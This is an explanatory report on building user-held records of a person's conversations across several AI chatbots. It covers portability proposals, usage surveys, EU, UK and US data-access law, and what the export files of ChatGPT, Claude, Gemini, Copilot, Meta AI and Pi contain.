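# User-held portable records of a person's interactions across many AI providers

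## What is a user-held record of AI interactions, and what is it for?

A user-held record of AI interactions is a single record of one person's interactions with several AI systems, controlled by that person. Nobody has one by default, because each provider (the company or body that runs an AI system and stores its logs) holds only part of the person's history. If someone talks to ChatGPT and then to Gemini, OpenAI stores the first conversation and Google stores the second, and neither company receives the other's log.

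Several groups have proposed ways to share or move these records between AI services. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a hub that would hold a person's conversations, summaries and tool logs from many applications, and each application would read from it and write to it. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open standard for moving what assistants remember about a person from one vendor to another. Most such proposals aim to make AI services easier to leave or to make them work better. They mostly don't address whether the same record could also let people see how AI systems have affected their beliefs, feelings and choices.

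### Transcripts and AI memory

The record can include transcripts and AI memory. A transcript contains the messages between a person and an AI system, with their times and settings. AI memory is the set of facts and inferences about the person that the system keeps and reuses in later conversations.

A memory entry can leave out important parts of the conversation behind it, as Tech Policy Press' *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* shows. The writer repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time, and found memory entries along the lines of "User prefers to be asked diagnostic questions one by one", but ChatGPT did not reliably comply. Someone who read only the memory entry might well assume that ChatGPT had respected the preference, because the requests and the replies that failed to follow them would appear only in the transcript.

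Memory also compresses conversations heavily. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Khemani said Claude's profile of a user is roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and ChatGPT's is roughly 4,000. At those sizes, months of conversation are reduced to a few pages. He also said Claude updates its profile every 24 hours and ChatGPT every few days. The previous version may be lost after an update unless someone saved it.

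Memory is a poor transcript, but it is evidence of what a system carried into the next conversation. If an assistant has stored the inference that a person plans to resign, that inference may also shape its replies about mortgages and holidays, and the visible messages might not reveal this. Anyone studying an assistant's influence would therefore want dated copies of its memory as well as the transcripts.

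### Three aims

The oldest reason for wanting such a record is to let a person who is unhappy with one provider take their history to another instead of starting from nothing. A closely related reason is better personalisation, where the person stays with several services and lets each of them draw on the whole history. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March, sets out this second aim in full. It starts from the observations that each system builds its own partial picture of a person, and that people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box, such as career doubts. It proposes a layer of memory that the user governs and many tools can consult.

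The remaining aim is to see cross-system influence, which is the combined effect of several AI systems on one person's beliefs, feelings or choices. For this purpose, the holder or someone the holder trusts reads the record.

These aims require keeping different things. To personalise its replies, a new assistant needs the fact that its user is vegetarian, but it hardly needs the conversation in which another assistant argued for vegetarianism. The Stanford participants accordingly ask for export formats "that preserve meaning rather than raw logs", and for routine operations to update, correct and retire old entries. This is sensible for personalisation but could ruin the record for tracing influence, since the raw log contains the assistants' replies, and a retired preference may be the very change that the holder wants to trace. The same report does ask for a modification history on every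 entry, which would preserve part of this evidence. It also says that memory systems "accumulate influence over months and years", but only in a complaint about benchmarks that test isolated tasks. It does not propose that people use the record to look for that influence.

### The Data Transfer Initiative's argument

The most sustained case for letting people take their AI data with them comes from the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes the movement of personal data between online services. It grew out of the Data Transfer Project, a collaboration of technology companies that began in 2018, and announced itself in March 2023, with Chris Riley as its first executive director (Data Transfer Initiative, 2023).

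Riley made the opening argument that November, in the Data Transfer Initiative's *The future of generative AI is personal*. He expected competition to depend less on the power of models and more on how well a service had adapted to its user. He imagined an artist who spends months teaching an image generator her preferences, some of which she could not put into words. If she cannot download that work, or a rival service cannot use it, her own effort ties her to the first provider.

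*Digging in on personal AI portability* (Data Transfer Initiative, June 2024) sorts the data that users might move between providers into input data (what the user types), output data (what the system replies) and observed data (what the system records of the user's activity, for instance through screen captures). It makes a case for including output data because the user's prompts help to produce the replies, so the exchange "arguably constitutes co-creation". It excludes derived data that a service produces for internal use and never shows to the user, but notes that a provider could exploit this by processing its observations by proprietary means and discarding the originals, which would leave the user no observed data to take.

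Practical work began with conversation histories. In August 2024, Inflection offered users of its assistant Pi a structured export, which the Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) presented as a way to start afresh elsewhere or donate one's history to research. Engineers can easily describe the form of a conversation, but it is harder to predict how a second model will process it. The initiative gave this as its reason for starting with text in *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025), which set out its idea of "open intersections". The phrase means that the points where users and businesses connect to AI systems should be open, but providers need not open up the models themselves.

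Five principles followed in August 2025, when Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, published them on the initiative's behalf. In substance they are:

1. Users should be able to download their personal data from AI services, and to request its direct transfer between services, in a structured, documented and machine-readable format.
2. The right should cover personal data, including personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour, and should stop short of training data and model weights.
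3. Export and import tools should follow an open technical specification, and services should exchange data on a reciprocal basis.
4. AI services should communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
5. In a direct transfer, each party should vet the other's security, privacy and authentication practices.

Riley's definition of personal data covers everything the user provides, the responses the service generates for them, and the activity data it collects and stores. It also covers data about the person from other sources if the service uses them for personalisation. It excludes data that a provider has combined with other people's data. The definition does not explicitly mention inferences, but the second principle appears to cover AI memory, which makes the 2025 position broader than the 2024 one.

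The AI systems' replies are the most valuable part of the record for studying influence. Without them, the record would show a person worrying, asking questions and perhaps changing their mind, but not what the AI systems had said in between.

However, the initiative did not write its principles with influence in mind. The full title of Riley's article, which refers to controlling personal AI data "so personal AI cannot control us", suggests a similar concern, but he relies on market pressure. "If we're not happy, we switch", he writes, and providers who know this have a reason to build services that leave people in control. A month later, in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (2025), he mentioned public alarm about "AI-induced psychosis" but again based his case on privacy and competition. The initiative's position page, *AI & Data Portability*, also explains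 the safety benefit by saying that providers will compete on quality once they cannot rely on lock-in.

This argument has a gap concerning influence. The ability to switch disciplines a provider only if users can tell that something is wrong. Someone whom an assistant has gradually persuaded may be content with it, and so see no reason to use portability to leave. A way to notice such influence would help, but none of the five principles includes one, though the data released under them could be used to build one.

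The Data Transfer Initiative has come closer to the question of influence elsewhere. One scenario on its position page concerns a student who uses their history with an AI tutor to prove authorship. The history shows what help the tutor offered, what the student wrote and how the student's understanding developed. Separating the student's contribution from the tutor's is closely related to asking how the tutor influenced the student. The initiative's *Data portability and researcher access* (May 2026) observed that data people give to researchers can help show how technology affects society. *Beyond Competition* (Sanderson, 2024), written with the initiative's support, had already used chatbots as a case study for this method, known as data donation. It pointed out that one participant can donate data from several platforms to the same study, so a study can combine a person's data across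 platforms. But the data go to researchers, who are interested in populations rather than the individual participant.

An even closer parallel is Helmit, a German start-up whose app monitors social media rather than chatbots. The app imports a child's social media data, scans them on the device for signs of grooming, coercion or bullying, and alerts the parents only when it finds a threat (Data Transfer Initiative, 2026). It uses exported data to detect harmful influence, but that influence comes from other people, and the app warns the parent rather than the child.

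### How many people use several AI systems

If nearly everyone used a single assistant, one provider would hold the whole history and there would be little to combine. The best US population figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The survey found that 49% of adults use AI chatbots. Among those users, 42% ask for medical advice and 20% for emotional support or advice, so a good deal of the use involves matters where influence on the user would be important.

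Pew Research Center also asked about seven chatbots by name. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, and dividing 116 by 49 gives about 2.4 chatbots per user.

Rounding alone puts that average anywhere between about 2.3 and 2.5, and "ever use" may mean daily use or a glance once a month. Some people who said they do not use chatbots may still have said yes to Meta AI or another named product, which would inflate the average. Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT but asked only half of the sample about each of the other six products, so nobody answered for all seven and the published shares do not show who uses which combination. The figures still allow a rough lower bound. If all the yes answers came from the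 49%, at least a fifth of users must use more than one chatbot, because a smaller group could not raise the average that far even if its members used all seven. The true share is probably much higher.

Using several platforms is much more common among enthusiasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed active users in late 2025 about which AI chat platforms they had used in the past six months. The 170 who gave complete answers named 2.83 on average; 82.4% named two or more and 52.9% three or more. Respondents came from Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% used AI chat daily or almost daily, so these percentages describe keen users, not the public. The number of platforms also doesn't always equal the number of providers. For example, the survey lists Meta's model Llama as a platform, but most of its Llama users reached it through third-party interfaces, whose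 operators may hold the logs.

How people divide tasks between assistants matters as much as how many assistants they use. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ten people who wrote 129 diary entries over four days and were then interviewed. All ten had a preferred model and used others for particular tasks. Four had the same favourite for work and private life, including one who used ChatGPT both for emotional support and for drafting workplace reports. Three reserved their main model for work, and three had separate favourites for work and personal matters. When someone has separate favourites, each provider could form a coherent but misleading picture of them.

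Participants also copied text between models. One would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask for a response, in order to "provoke a debate". In each case, text moved between providers only because the user moved it. Four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining themselves again to another seemed too much trouble, which lends some support to the initiative's concern about lock-in. However, the sample was very small. Participants were 23 to 29 years old and mostly at ease with technology, and the researchers chose them because they already combined models. The study can therefore illustrate these habits, but not establish how common they are.

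### One decision, three assistants

For example, someone might spend twelve weeks deciding whether to leave a job and discuss it with three assistants from different providers, in 30 conversations with assistant A, 12 with B and 6 with C. In some of these conversations, the replies encourage leaving.

| Assistant | Conversations | Replies encourage leaving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 60% |
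| B | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| C | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| All three | 48 | 32 | 67% |

Provider A can examine its 30 conversations and find encouragement in 18 of them. It has no log of the person's 18 conversations with other providers, 14 of which also contained encouragement. Provider C has one conversation a fortnight, far too few to suggest that its assistant plays a part in a major decision. No provider can tell from its own log that 32 of the 48 conversations contained encouragement, or even that the person consulted anyone else, unless the person mentions it.

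When the record is split among three providers, losing the order of events matters more than losing the totals. Each provider could report a count and anybody could add them up, but the sum would not show the order. Suppose that in week three A's reply favours resigning, and the person pastes it into B and asks for a second opinion. B's reply agrees. To the person this may feel like two independent advisers reaching the same view, although B was responding to A's reply. Provider B holds the pasted fragment, but not the question that produced it or the 29 other conversations with A. The connection between the two replies becomes visible only when the transcripts are placed side by side in order of time. Even then, 32 out of 48 measures what the person read, not whether any of it changed their mind.

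The claim to be tested is that only the person can join these parts. It is appealing because the person took part in all 48 conversations, has the passwords to all three accounts, and in many places has a legal right to ask for the data. The strict version is that nobody else could assemble the same picture at all. A single counterexample would disprove it, such as an employer or browser maker that can see all three services. The weaker version is that only the person could practically do it. To disprove that, someone else would have to be able to obtain the conversations lawfully, at a reasonable cost, and with no more intrusion than the person would accept.

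## What does the law let a person take from an AI provider?

In the European Union, a person can ask an AI provider for a copy of nearly everything it stores about them. The right to receive data in a form other software can reuse covers much less data. Both rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. The EU adopted it in 2016, years before chatbots became common, so applying it to a conversation often means arguing from cases about exam scripts or dental records.

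### Access and portability under the GDPR

Article 15 gives a person the right to request a copy of their personal data from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must also explain why it holds the data, who has received them, how long it will keep them, and where it got any data that did not come from the person. The first copy is free. The controller has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

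A person does not have to give a reason for requesting their data. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023, in a case about a patient who wanted his dental records because he suspected malpractice. Someone who wants their chat history in order to see how an assistant has influenced them can therefore use Article 15 as it stands. However, the provider only has to answer an electronic request in a "commonly used electronic form". It could send a thousand-page PDF, which would be hard to merge with other records.

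Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability, requires the controller to give a person their data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. If the person asks, the controller must also send the data directly to another controller where technically feasible. But the right covers only personal data that the person "provided", and only if the controller processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract.

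A user's rights over chat logs can depend on the provider's legal basis for keeping them. A provider that stores a conversation so that the user can reopen it will probably rely on its contract with the user. If it keeps another copy to detect abuse or improve its models, it may rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, in which case Article 20 does not cover that copy. Article 15 applies whatever the legal basis.

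Direct transfer has had little practical effect so far. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a nearly identical British version of the GDPR. Its *Right to data portability* tells organisations to judge technical feasibility request by request and says they need not build systems compatible with anyone else's. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative describes direct transfer of AI data as, with few exceptions, a work in progress, and doubts that technical feasibility is still a plausible excuse.

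Requests must also go to the data controller. For a personal account, this is normally the AI company. For an account that an employer supplies, it is usually the employer, so someone who uses one assistant at work and another at home may have to send separate requests to their employer and the AI company.

### Prompts, replies, memory and hidden inferences

Regulators distinguish between data that people supply, data that a service observes about them, and data that it infers. For portability requests, the ICO interprets "provided" data to include observed data such as search history, location and raw smart meter readings. It excludes data the organisation creates from these, such as a user profile. People can still get inferred data through an access request, and if someone making a portability request clearly wants inferred data as well, the ICO requires the organisation to include it.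 The safest course is to send one letter that invokes both the portability and access rights and names each kind of data.

A person's prompts count as supplied data because the person typed them, so both articles cover them if the other conditions hold. Conversations held without logging in are a harder case, because the provider may not know whose they are. The ICO treats pseudonymous data as portable if they can be clearly linked to the individual, for instance because the individual provides the identifier.

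The AI's replies, which matter most for tracing influence, are the hardest case. Article 15 covers a reply only if it is personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script were the trainee's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A reply such as "you sound ready to resign" easily meets that test, but an explanation of how pensions work might not. A provider could argue that general advice is like the legal analysis in a residence application, which the court held in 2014 was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about him in it were.

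The person can answer that the advice responds to their question, sits in their account and may have affected what they did. The court also held in 2023 that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, and that this can require whole documents when extracts would not be enough. A person's messages are hard to understand without the replies, so the case for access to the replies looks stronger than the case against it. But no court appears to have applied these rulings to a chatbot.

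Article 20 is less promising as a way to obtain the system's replies. The provider's system generates each reply from the user's prompt, which seems very similar to a category the ICO excludes, data created from what someone has provided. The Data Transfer Initiative's view that user and system create the exchange together supports including replies, but it is a policy argument, not a legal ruling. A provider that includes replies in its export file may be doing so by choice.

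An AI assistant's memory can contain both facts the user supplied and conclusions the assistant inferred. If a user tells an assistant to remember that she is vegetarian, Article 20 should cover that fact. If the assistant infers from forty conversations that she is anxious about money, only Article 15 applies on the ICO's reading, even if she can see the entry in her settings, because the ICO's test is who created the data.

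Hidden inferences might include an estimate of the user's age, a guess about their mood or a label that marks them as a safety risk. If the provider stores these with the user's account, they are personal data, and Article 15 covers them in principle, but Article 20 does not. Neither article helps with an inference that the model forms while writing a reply and never stores, since the provider has nothing to copy. The provider may also refuse to disclose some details to protect trade secrets or other people.

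Even a full answer includes only the data the provider holds at the time. Someone who requested a copy of their memory profile every month, when the provider updates it daily, would see at most 12 of roughly 365 versions a year, unless the provider kept the old ones. They might get fewer, because a controller can refuse "excessive" requests, and the ICO's examples include requests that repeat earlier ones.

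### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law, would fix the snapshot problem if it applied to chatbots. It regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services such as search engines, browsers and app stores. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and any third party they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data the users provide or generate by using the service.

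The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, drafted guidelines with the Commission on how this data portability should work. A user could request past and future data together, choose which kinds of data and what period to include, and keep receiving data for as long as they have the account. The right would apply whatever the legal basis for processing the data, unlike Article 20. It would also cover data stored only on the user's device. Gatekeepers could not restrict what third parties do with the data, so a tool for studying AI influence would have the same claim to it as a rival service.

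The draft excludes derived and inferred data, so it would not let users take an assistant's conclusions about them. It is unclear whether they could take a chatbot's replies, because the draft includes data created "at the request of the end user" but excludes data that the gatekeeper creates from what the user provided, and replies fit both descriptions. The European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) reports over 100 responses to the draft. The Commission expected to finish the guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

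For now, these details matter little to chatbot users, because the European Commission had designated no chatbot when it completed its first review of the law in April 2026. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, including Google Search, WhatsApp, Chrome and Windows, but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers on the review, treats AI that forms an integral part of a designated service as already covered. The duty might therefore apply to an AI answer within Google Search but not to Gemini's answer to the same question in its own app.

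Many respondents to the European Commission's review of the Digital Markets Act asked for its obligations to cover AI and cloud computing, but the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules, according to *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026). The Commission did promise to assess whether some AI services should count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the law.

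Whether chatbots qualify depends on the legal definition of a virtual assistant, quoted in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld. A virtual assistant must process demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, provide access to other services or control physical devices. Legislators had Alexa and Siri in mind. A chatbot that only answers questions arguably falls outside the definition, but one that books tables and sends email seems to fall within it.

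The assessment has moved beyond the definition to user numbers, which large technology companies were giving the Commission for their assistants by June 2026, according to Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation*. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Its owner must also be large enough. ChatGPT seems to pass the monthly user test easily. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a figure of 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone. It is less obvious who would count as a chatbot's business users. A company has six months to comply after designation, so a designation in December 2026 would give users nothing until the middle of 2027.

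Vermeulen and Lemoine were writing about the DMA, which is easy to confuse with the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, but it does not have to give users a portable record. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine thought that a designation under the DMA no longer looked far-fetched, but by early September it had not happened.

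### The Digital Omnibus and the Data Act

The EU may narrow the right of access. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could undo much of the benefit of the dental patient's case. Someone who requests their transcripts to learn whether an assistant pushed them towards resigning is not obviously protecting their data, so a provider could call the request an abuse.

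People already use access requests for such wider purposes. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, reports that Uber drivers used them to defend their rights as workers. Her article covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Controllers, however, complain that some people file requests only to provoke a mistake and then claim compensation. A rule limited to that tactic would not affect the study of influence, but the Commission's wording is broader.

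The amendment is not yet law. The member states announced on 21 October that they had agreed their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they must still negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. That would help anyone building a record, since a narrower definition would reduce the data covered by both the access and portability rights. The German journalist Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), nonetheless summed up their position as protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection.

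The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has limited relevance here. Its best-known rules give people the data from connected products such as cars and thermostats, in real time where feasible. They extend to virtual assistants, but only for interactions with such a product. The rules may cover a command to a voice assistant to turn down the heating, but they do not cover a conversation about leaving a job.

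A separate chapter of the Data Act, on switching between cloud services, lets customers take "exportable data", which the Act defines to include input and output data that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. That would cover an AI's replies more clearly than anything in the GDPR. But a consumer chatbot would have to count as a "data processing service", a term that legislators wrote for cloud computing. The definition can include software that customers use over the internet, so a chatbot could plausibly qualify, though this seems to be untested. The right is also meant to help customers switch or leave, and does not provide a continuously updated copy. The Omnibus would loosen some of these duties for small businesses, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

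### The United Kingdom and the United States

After Brexit the UK kept its own version of Articles 15 and 20, so the analysis of prompts, replies and memory is much the same there. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, limits access requests to what a reasonable and proportionate search would find. It also lets ministers create "smart data" schemes, under which companies in a chosen sector must share customers' data with the customers or with services they authorise. Such a scheme could cover AI providers, but ministers would first have to make regulations for that sector. The ICO is reviewing its portability guidance in light of the Act.

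The United States has no general federal right of access, and state laws vary. California's privacy law lets residents ask a business for the specific pieces of personal information it has collected about them. It applies to companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $26 million, which the main AI providers exceed. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences a business draws to profile someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, even if they generated them internally, but not the algorithms behind them. Since 2025 the definition has also covered personal information in AI systems that can output it.

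California law is therefore clearer than European law about hidden inferences. But it requires a machine-readable format, where feasible, only for information obtained "from the consumer", which leaves the same doubt as "provided" does in Article 20 about whether replies and memory are covered. A business also has to answer only two such requests a year from the same consumer, so the law is a poor way to keep track of a memory profile that changes daily.

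Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, comes closer to the continuous model. It requires social media companies to let users share their data with other services through open interfaces and keep that data up to date. Its terms do not cover private conversations with a chatbot. The Data Transfer Initiative notes that legislators have proposed similar laws in several other states, and that there were more than 1,100 AI-related bills in US states in 2025. It expects these two trends to meet, but it identifies no bill that would entitle people to their chatbot histories.

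| Law | Who must comply | What data | Format | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 (EU and UK) | Any controller, including AI providers | All personal data, including inferences | Commonly used electronic form | No |
| GDPR Article 20 (EU and UK) | Any controller relying on consent or contract | Supplied and observed data; replies untested | Structured and machine-readable | No |
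| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Designated gatekeepers; no stand-alone chatbot by September 2026 | Supplied and observed data; replies unclear | Immediately usable, for example through a programming interface | Yes |
| Data Act, connected products | Companies holding data from connected products | Product data, including commands given through an assistant | Machine-readable | Where feasible |
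| Data Act, cloud switching | Cloud services; chatbots untested | Input and output data | Machine-readable | No |
| California privacy law | Larger businesses | Personal information, including inferences | Machine-readable where feasible, for data obtained from the consumer | No, two requests a year |
| Utah Digital Choice Act | Social media companies | Users' social media data | Open protocol | Yes |

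### Whose interests portability law serves

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues argue in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025) that European portability rights mainly reinforce the interests of companies. A person can ask one company to pass data to another, but the data stay in systems that companies control, and the person's own control is partial and often illusory. They instead propose giving people the freedom to gather all their data in a secure personal space, where AI "doctors, coaches, advisors" could work on the combined history. Such a space could also hold the record needed to examine how AI systems have influenced its owner, though the paper does not discuss this use.

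The criticism fits Article 20 well because the right excludes inferences, which make up much of what a company has learned. It is less fair to the Digital Markets Act. In its answers on the review, the Commission counts around 40 outside developers who use gatekeepers' interfaces to move people's data. Some of their tools let people combine data from several platforms, though most of those tools belong to companies too. Fenwick and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. One of the four co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes this personal approach to data, and another runs a venture capital firm.

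Security is the strongest argument for limits. A complete chat history is valuable to a thief, and a provider is no longer responsible for what happens to it after handing it over. The ICO advises organisations to warn people that their own storage may be less secure than the organisation's. Under the EDPB's draft, a gatekeeper may ask a third party who it is and whether data will leave Europe, but not whether it has suffered data breaches. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that responded to the consultation, objects that the draft gives less weight to the risks of portability than to those of sharing search data, and stops gatekeepers from using the most effective safeguards.

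This objection seems right about breaches. Even the Data Transfer Initiative's principles call for security vetting. The draft raises a reasonable fear that gatekeepers would use such checks to keep rivals out, and it argues that past breaches do not necessarily predict future ones. Independent vetting could meet both concerns. The initiative has piloted a registry that vets the companies receiving data, so the provider losing a customer doesn't have to vet them.

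Trade secrets justify withholding less than providers may want to withhold. A stored inference that someone is likely to cancel their subscription reveals little about the model that produced it, and the California attorney general drew roughly this distinction between inferences and models. In a 2025 case about a credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that a company invoking trade secrets against an access request cannot decide the matter alone. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

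Other people's data are harder to separate out, because people talk to chatbots about their partners, children and colleagues. The ICO thinks it is generally fine to return such details to the person who supplied them, but wants everyone's agreement where several people supplied the data jointly, as with a joint bank account. A group chat with an AI could raise the same issue. The EDPB's draft would have gatekeepers include other people's data but offer tools to filter them out. Filtering might protect a spouse's privacy, but it would make a conversation about the marriage hard to follow. The GDPR does not apply to someone who keeps the record purely for personal use, so they could keep such conversations whole. This exemption would not cover a company that analyses the record for them.

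### Separate copies, not a joined record

None of these laws entitles a person to a record joined across providers, because each duty covers only the data that one organisation holds. The person in the previous section who consulted three assistants about leaving a job would have to make three requests and would receive three files, possibly in different formats. Article 20 would clearly cover the prompts in all 48 conversations, but it is unclear whether it would cover the 32 replies that encouraged resignation.

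Direct transfer could in theory combine some of a person's records. Providers A and B could both send the person's data to C, which would then hold everything Article 20 covers. But C does not have to accept the data, and the ICO expects a recipient to keep only what is relevant to its purposes. A third party with authorised access to several gatekeepers could do better by combining continuous streams from all of them, but the Commission would first have to designate the chatbots.

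The ICO expressly mentions keeping exported data in a personal data store, which is storage the person controls, and nothing in Article 20 prevents someone from combining files from different companies there. In Europe, at least, the law helps people get copies of their data, and they may build a user-held record from those copies, but they cannot demand such a record from anyone.

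## What do the providers' export and import tools contain?

The main AI providers have download tools in their account settings, so people rarely need to make a formal legal request for their chat histories. The files usually contain both sides of each conversation, which is more than Article 20 clearly guarantees. They contain much less about why the assistant replied as it did. Tools for loading a history into another assistant are newer, and some transfer only a summary.

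### How to request an export

ChatGPT users can request an export in their settings or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, a website for data requests. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says delivery can take up to seven days, but Epoch AI, a research group with a tool for analysing these files, tells users to expect the email within a few minutes to a few hours. Claude users must start the export from the website or the desktop app, and Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* warns that the download link may work only once.

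Google exports Gemini data through Takeout, its general download service. According to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*, the box marked "Gemini" covers Gems, which are customised versions of the assistant. The chats are under "My Activity", so someone who ticks only "Gemini" gets no conversations.

Microsoft's export is the most direct. *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes a button that downloads a file straight to the user's device, although conversations in Word, Excel and other office apps need a separate export. Pi, the companion app whose export the Data Transfer Initiative praised in 2024, puts the whole history in a single file. According to Pi's *Export and share chat history safely, with limits and tips*, a long history takes longer to prepare. Pi's *How do I copy, export, or share a conversation safely?* states that users cannot export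 individual chats.

Meta AI's export has the longest delay, up to 30 days. Meta lists four sources for the export: the Meta AI app, the Meta.ai website, the Vibes app and Meta's AI glasses. WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger are not on the list, though people can also talk to Meta AI there. To get a copy of a chat with a business that uses Meta's AI, the user types a command into that chat. Meta advises doing this before deleting or closing the chat.

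| Assistant | Where to request | Delay | Time to download | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings or Privacy Portal | Up to 7 days | 24 hours, if requested in settings | ZIP with a browser viewer and JSON files |
| Claude | Settings, on the web or desktop | "Small delay" | 24 hours | ZIP with JSON files |
| Gemini | Google Takeout | A few hours to a few days | 7 days | HTML, or JSON if the user selects it |
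| Copilot | Microsoft privacy dashboard | None mentioned | Immediate download | CSV |
| Meta AI | Settings, in the app or on the web | Up to 30 days | 4 days | HTML or JSON |
| Pi | Account settings | Depends on length of history | Not stated | One JSON file |

JSON is a text format that software can read easily, CSV is a simple spreadsheet format, and HTML is the format of web pages. Because the delays differ, someone who requests all six files on the same morning may receive histories that end on different days. Google and Meta can send exports repeatedly to an outside storage service, which makes it easier to keep a record up to date.

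Chats are harder to export from work accounts. OpenAI offers no self-service export for ChatGPT Business or Enterprise, so employees have to ask whoever runs the workspace. Members of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can export their own chats only after an owner of the organisation allows it.

### What the files contain

The providers' help pages give more detail on how to get an export file than on what it contains. The best descriptions come from Portable AI Memory, a project developing a shared format for memories and conversations. It documented the ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot files as they were in February 2026, and warns that providers may change them without notice.

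In the table below, "not found" means the project's lists of files and fields do not include the item. "Not stated" means the provider's export instructions do not settle the question.

| Assistant | Replies | Times | Model version | Attachments | AI memory | Deleted chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Often | Images, audio and some other files | Not found | No |
| Claude | Yes | Yes | Not found | Voice recordings, but not original uploads | Yes | Not stated |
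| Gemini | Yes | Yes | Not found | Uploads and generated media | Not found | Not stated |
| Copilot | Yes, except in the Windows apps file | Yes | Not found | Some images | Not found | Not stated |
| Meta AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Some media | Not stated | No |
| Pi | Probably | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Portable AI Memory's *Microsoft / Copilot* describes four files, and the one for Windows apps contains only the time, the app and the user's prompt. If the six conversations with assistant C in the earlier example about leaving a job had taken place in those apps, the record would contain the person's questions but none of C's answers. Those six conversations couldn't be counted, so the number with encouragement would fall from 32 out of 48 to 27 out of 42.

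Gemini's file includes the replies but does not group them into conversations. Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini* calls it an activity log, with each entry containing one prompt, one response, a time and a web link. To rebuild a conversation, software has to take its identifier from the link, group the entries that share it, and sort them by time. The log can include only what Google stored. For spoken chats in Gemini Live, Google saves transcripts, audio and shared video if the user has left the Keep Activity setting on.

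Of these exports, only Claude's is known to include AI memory. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, based on a real export of 90 conversations, describes a separate memory file with one block of text about the user and further notes on each project. The file is a snapshot, so it leaves out earlier versions of the memory. Since June 2026, ChatGPT's memory can update its entries as time passes, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026), so a copy that a user made by hand would also leave out earlier versions.

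Without the model version, a change in an assistant's behaviour is hard to explain. If an assistant becomes more flattering in May, the cause could be a new model or a change in how the person writes to it. Public release dates would help a little, but users on different plans may get different models, and many services let users choose their model.

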